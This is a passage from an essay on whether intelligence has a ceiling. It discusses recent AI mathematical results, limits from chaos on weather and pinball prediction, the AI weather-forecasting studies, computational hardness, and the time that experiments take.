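Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has been at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky considers the path from chimpanzee-level intelligence to people too short to contain even one. His conclusion follows only if the step couldn't have happened earlier in some other clever animal. Carter himself suggested that a final breakthrough in the brain was a hard step.

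The hard-steps model is disputed. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there were no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the model, partly because it would also explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

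Observer selection weakens the claim that human-level intelligence is easy to reach. It has little bearing on how much higher intelligence could go, because people could exist whether or not greater intelligence is possible.

### What machines have already done

In April 2025 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adopted "no human ceiling" as a planning assumption. The paper argued that AI already outperformed the best people at several tasks, that systems were becoming more general, and that nobody had given a principled reason for progress to stop at the human level. The last point is weak on its own, because a limit could exist even if nobody has found an argument for it.

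AI systems learn from human writing and might only imitate it, which could limit their capability. In 2017, DeepMind avoided this limit in Go with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this result left open whether machines could surpass people at research.

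A mathematical result reported in 2026 suggests that human intelligence is not near a ceiling. The long-open smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture holds that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing spaces that match the sphere only continuously. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has confirmed the main result.

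A month earlier, a research system running an Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2009 and limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

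A third result came from detective work rather than mathematics. A US standard adopted in 2000 for digital signatures, which prove that a message is genuine, relies on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation. Anthropic reports in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that a Claude model worked out in less than half an hour that the agency had made them with an ordinary random number generator started from a clock. Human searchers had followed a false lead about a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

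Machines still fall short of people at much ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The best agent had managed 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Kelly's picture of many separate abilities describes these systems fairly well for now, but the rapid rise in scores does not suggest that the weaker abilities must stay weak.

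The proofs are direct evidence that machines can outdo human minds at abstract research, so that claim no longer needs an analogy with birds, enzymes or chimpanzees. Analogy and extrapolation are still needed to support the claims that a single system will surpass people at everything and that it will do so by a wide margin, as well as Forethought's estimate that software efficiency can improve by twelve more orders of magnitude.

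A weaker kind of ceiling could still exist. Perhaps people can understand anything a machine discovers, given enough time, and machines only get there sooner. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) imagines such a rule, in which a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky doubts it, because some people never manage to understand linear algebra. Such a person could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain with pencil and paper, one step at a time, and still not understand the subject. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) reports that human experts have worked through and understood the machine's proof. But understanding a finished proof is usually easier than finding one, so a single success is little evidence that people will be able to follow everything machines discover.

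## Chaotic systems that more intelligence cannot predict

Machines have surpassed people at some mathematical research, which depends mostly on thinking. Predicting the physical world also takes measurements, and in chaotic systems a tiny measurement error soon ruins the forecast. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argue that no real intelligence could do this, however much computing power it had. They agree that machines could go well beyond people at many tasks, but argue that at others chaos imposes a "low ceiling" that even a superintelligence could not pass.

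### How chaos limits prediction

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An initial error ε₀ grows to about ε₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. This takes a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

Better instruments reduce the initial error ε₀, but the prediction horizon T grows only with the logarithm of that reduction. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times more precise then extend T by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise, and random noise of the kind that limits eyes and bacteria would stop any instrument long before it reached that precision.

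Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies this reasoning to three round disks near the top of a pinball table. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between them is 5 centimetres. The player wants the ball to bounce among them for as long as possible. If the ball is off course by a small distance d, it hits the curved edge at a point where the surface is turned by an extra angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, and by the next disk the ball is off course by at least

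(2L/R) × d = 5d.

After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹², to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next one. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three predictable bounces, so making it a million times more accurate adds only about nine more.

Heninger also claims that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That is wrong for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre a second, the uncertainty principle allows an initial error as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But the correction makes little difference, because ten million times more precision raises the limit only from 12 bounces to 22.

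### Where the two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from

The weather is the best-studied chaotic system. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and scientists extrapolated from this that the weather could be forecast no more than about two weeks ahead.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a stricter limit. Air moves in eddies of every size, and the small ones change fastest. An error in small eddies spreads to eddies twice as large, then to larger ones, and each step takes longer than the last. In a standard model of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies the time for a step by 0.63. If the last step takes a time t, all the steps together take at most

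t × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = t/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7t,

however small the eddies in which the error began. In ordinary chaos, every thousandfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days. Here each improvement adds less than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed limit, which Lorenz put at about two weeks for the largest weather patterns. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stricter limit.

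In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) looked for the limit of weather prediction in a conventional forecasting model, which solves the equations of physics. They reduced the starting errors in steps from today's size to a thousandth of that. Forecasts stayed useful for steadily longer until the errors were about a tenth of today's. After that the gains shrank, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. That figure depends on how much forecast error one tolerates, and other simulations have given 15 to 20 days.

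### Month-long forecasts in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather. They searched for starting states from which GraphCast would have predicted the weather correctly:

1. They started GraphCast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere at a past date and ran it for two days.
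2. They compared the result with the actual weather and calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error.
3. They adjusted the starting values slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this up to 100 times.
4. They lengthened the forecast by three days and continued from the adjusted state.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases they continued the adjustments to 32 days. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns then remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

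Vonich and Hakim describe this as an existence proof, and it shows only that such starting states exist. Their method requires knowing the weather in advance, and they leave open whether anyone could find these states in time for a real forecast. Hindsight helps a great deal in a chaotic system. If a random knock deflects a pinball at its eighth bounce, nobody could have predicted its path at launch, but someone who had filmed the game could usually find a slightly different launch that produces almost the same path without the knock.

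The starting states would also be extremely hard to measure. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day, so over 30 days they grow about a billionfold (2³⁰). An adjustment to the starting state therefore has to be about a billion times smaller than the error it prevents a month later. Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits instead of 7, to make adjustments whose benefit lasted beyond two weeks.

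Voosen (2025) reports in *30-day forecast?* that experts also doubt whether the adjusted states match the real atmosphere. If they did, they should improve the forecasts of any good model. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data, which explains part of the difference, but part of GraphCast's larger gain probably came from cancelling its own faults. Some adjustments look like real corrections, because on average they strengthened tropical air circulation, which other observations suggest the original data understate.

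Another objection is that AI weather models may leave out the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig tested six of them, including GraphCast, and none reproduced it in a physically consistent way. In some, small errors grew quickly only because of rounding noise. This noise disappeared from two of the models when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace AI models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained neural networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well, but errors grew about eight times too slowly. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the fast growth of errors, but their forecasts were about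 seven times worse. So leaving out the butterfly effect may help AI models forecast well, but it makes them poor tools for measuring how much the effect matters.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, which they think would be unlikely if small disturbances soon disrupted the largest patterns. As a compromise, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) applies the two-week limit to the complete state of the atmosphere and a longer one to slow, planet-sized patterns. The limit may therefore be longer for some purposes than meteorologists thought, but nobody has yet shown this with forecasts made in advance.

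### What AI has improved in real forecasts

AI has improved shorter-range forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that its hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, can give an extra day of warning. The model, described in *Nature* that August, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was about 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the main European forecasting system and 335 for GenCast, an earlier Google model.

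Those figures come from tests on the storms of 2023 to 2025, but the model has also done well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model had so far predicted storms' paths in 2026 better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

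These gains used headroom that was already there and did not move the limit. Physics had always allowed better forecasts a few days ahead. If errors doubled every two days, reducing them from 370 to 230 kilometres would add

2 × log₂(370/230) ≈ 1.4 days,

which is close to the reported gain. More headroom remains. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about 10 days, and one study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that starting errors a tenth as large would extend it to about 15 in the middle latitudes. *WeatherNext 3*, a newer DeepMind model, already improves on earlier forecasts by using the latest satellite data and a finer grid.

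### Acting without long forecasts

Heninger and Johnson argue that without better predictions to plan with, "intelligence becomes much less useful". Critics answered that controlling a system is a different problem from predicting it. For example, a pinball player who can see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce can keep it among the disks indefinitely. The error grows to only about half a millimetre before the next nudge, so the player never needs to predict more than a few bounces ahead.

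Chaos even reduces the force such control needs, because a small nudge has a large effect. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold a chaotic system on a chosen path with small, well-timed changes. But feedback requires a way to act on the system as well as frequent measurements, so nobody can yet steer a hurricane, even with good satellite tracking.

Another option is to avoid the chaos. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. The 12-bounce limit on prediction still holds, but it doesn't limit their scores. In the LessWrong discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter made the same point about AI, saying that an AI asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that didn't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example,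 a town can build a flood wall without knowing when the next flood will come.

An agent may also need only a small advantage over its rivals. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with a single zero it keeps an average of 2.7 per cent of the money bet. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict single events, but add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

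Heninger and Johnson are especially interested in the human brain. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, and if whole brains do too, a machine could not predict a person's choices far ahead. Heninger and Johnson suggest that this would make people harder to manipulate, although they consider it unsolved whether whole brains are chaotic. The protection might be weak, because manipulation can also work by feedback. A salesperson can notice each reaction and respond to it without foreseeing the whole conversation.

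### Perfect play and hard computation

People already do some tasks almost perfectly, which leaves little room for improvement. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake, and an attentive adult can learn never to lose, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that adult. Go has far too many possible positions for people to play it perfectly, which left AlphaGo Zero plenty of room to surpass human champions.

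Other problems are hard to solve at large sizes because the computation they need grows too fast. One example is finding the shortest route that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start. A standard exact method takes about n²2ⁿ steps. For 100 cities this is about 10³⁴ steps, which would take a Rubin chip about 8 billion years at 5 × 10¹⁶ steps a second. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time. The number of cities it can handle grows roughly logarithmically with computing power, just as the length of a forecast for a chaotic system grows with precision.

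Computer scientists believe but have not proved that every exact method for finding the shortest route through a set of points needs exponential time in the worst cases. Most practical cases are easier. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Computers can also quickly find routes within a few per cent of the shortest, which is good enough for many purposes.

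### The time that experiments take

Faster thinking doesn't make crops grow or patients recover any sooner. Suppose that a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If a machine thinks s times faster than people, the project takes

9/s + 1 years.

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people finishes in just over a year, about a tenth of the time people would take, and thinking even faster cannot bring the total below one year.

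As with mechanosynthesis, choosing experiments better or running them in parallel could shorten the wait, except where each experiment depends on the result of the last. Researchers have to wait five years to observe directly whether a drug still prevents strokes after five years, though they could predict the outcome sooner if they found a reliable early sign.

Old records sometimes let researchers test predictions without waiting for new data. Vonich and Hakim checked hundreds of forecasts against decades of existing weather observations. A new drug or molecular machine has no such record, so someone has to make it and test it. How long that takes depends on the field. A fast-growing bacterial culture doubles in 20 minutes, while an orchard takes years to bear fruit.
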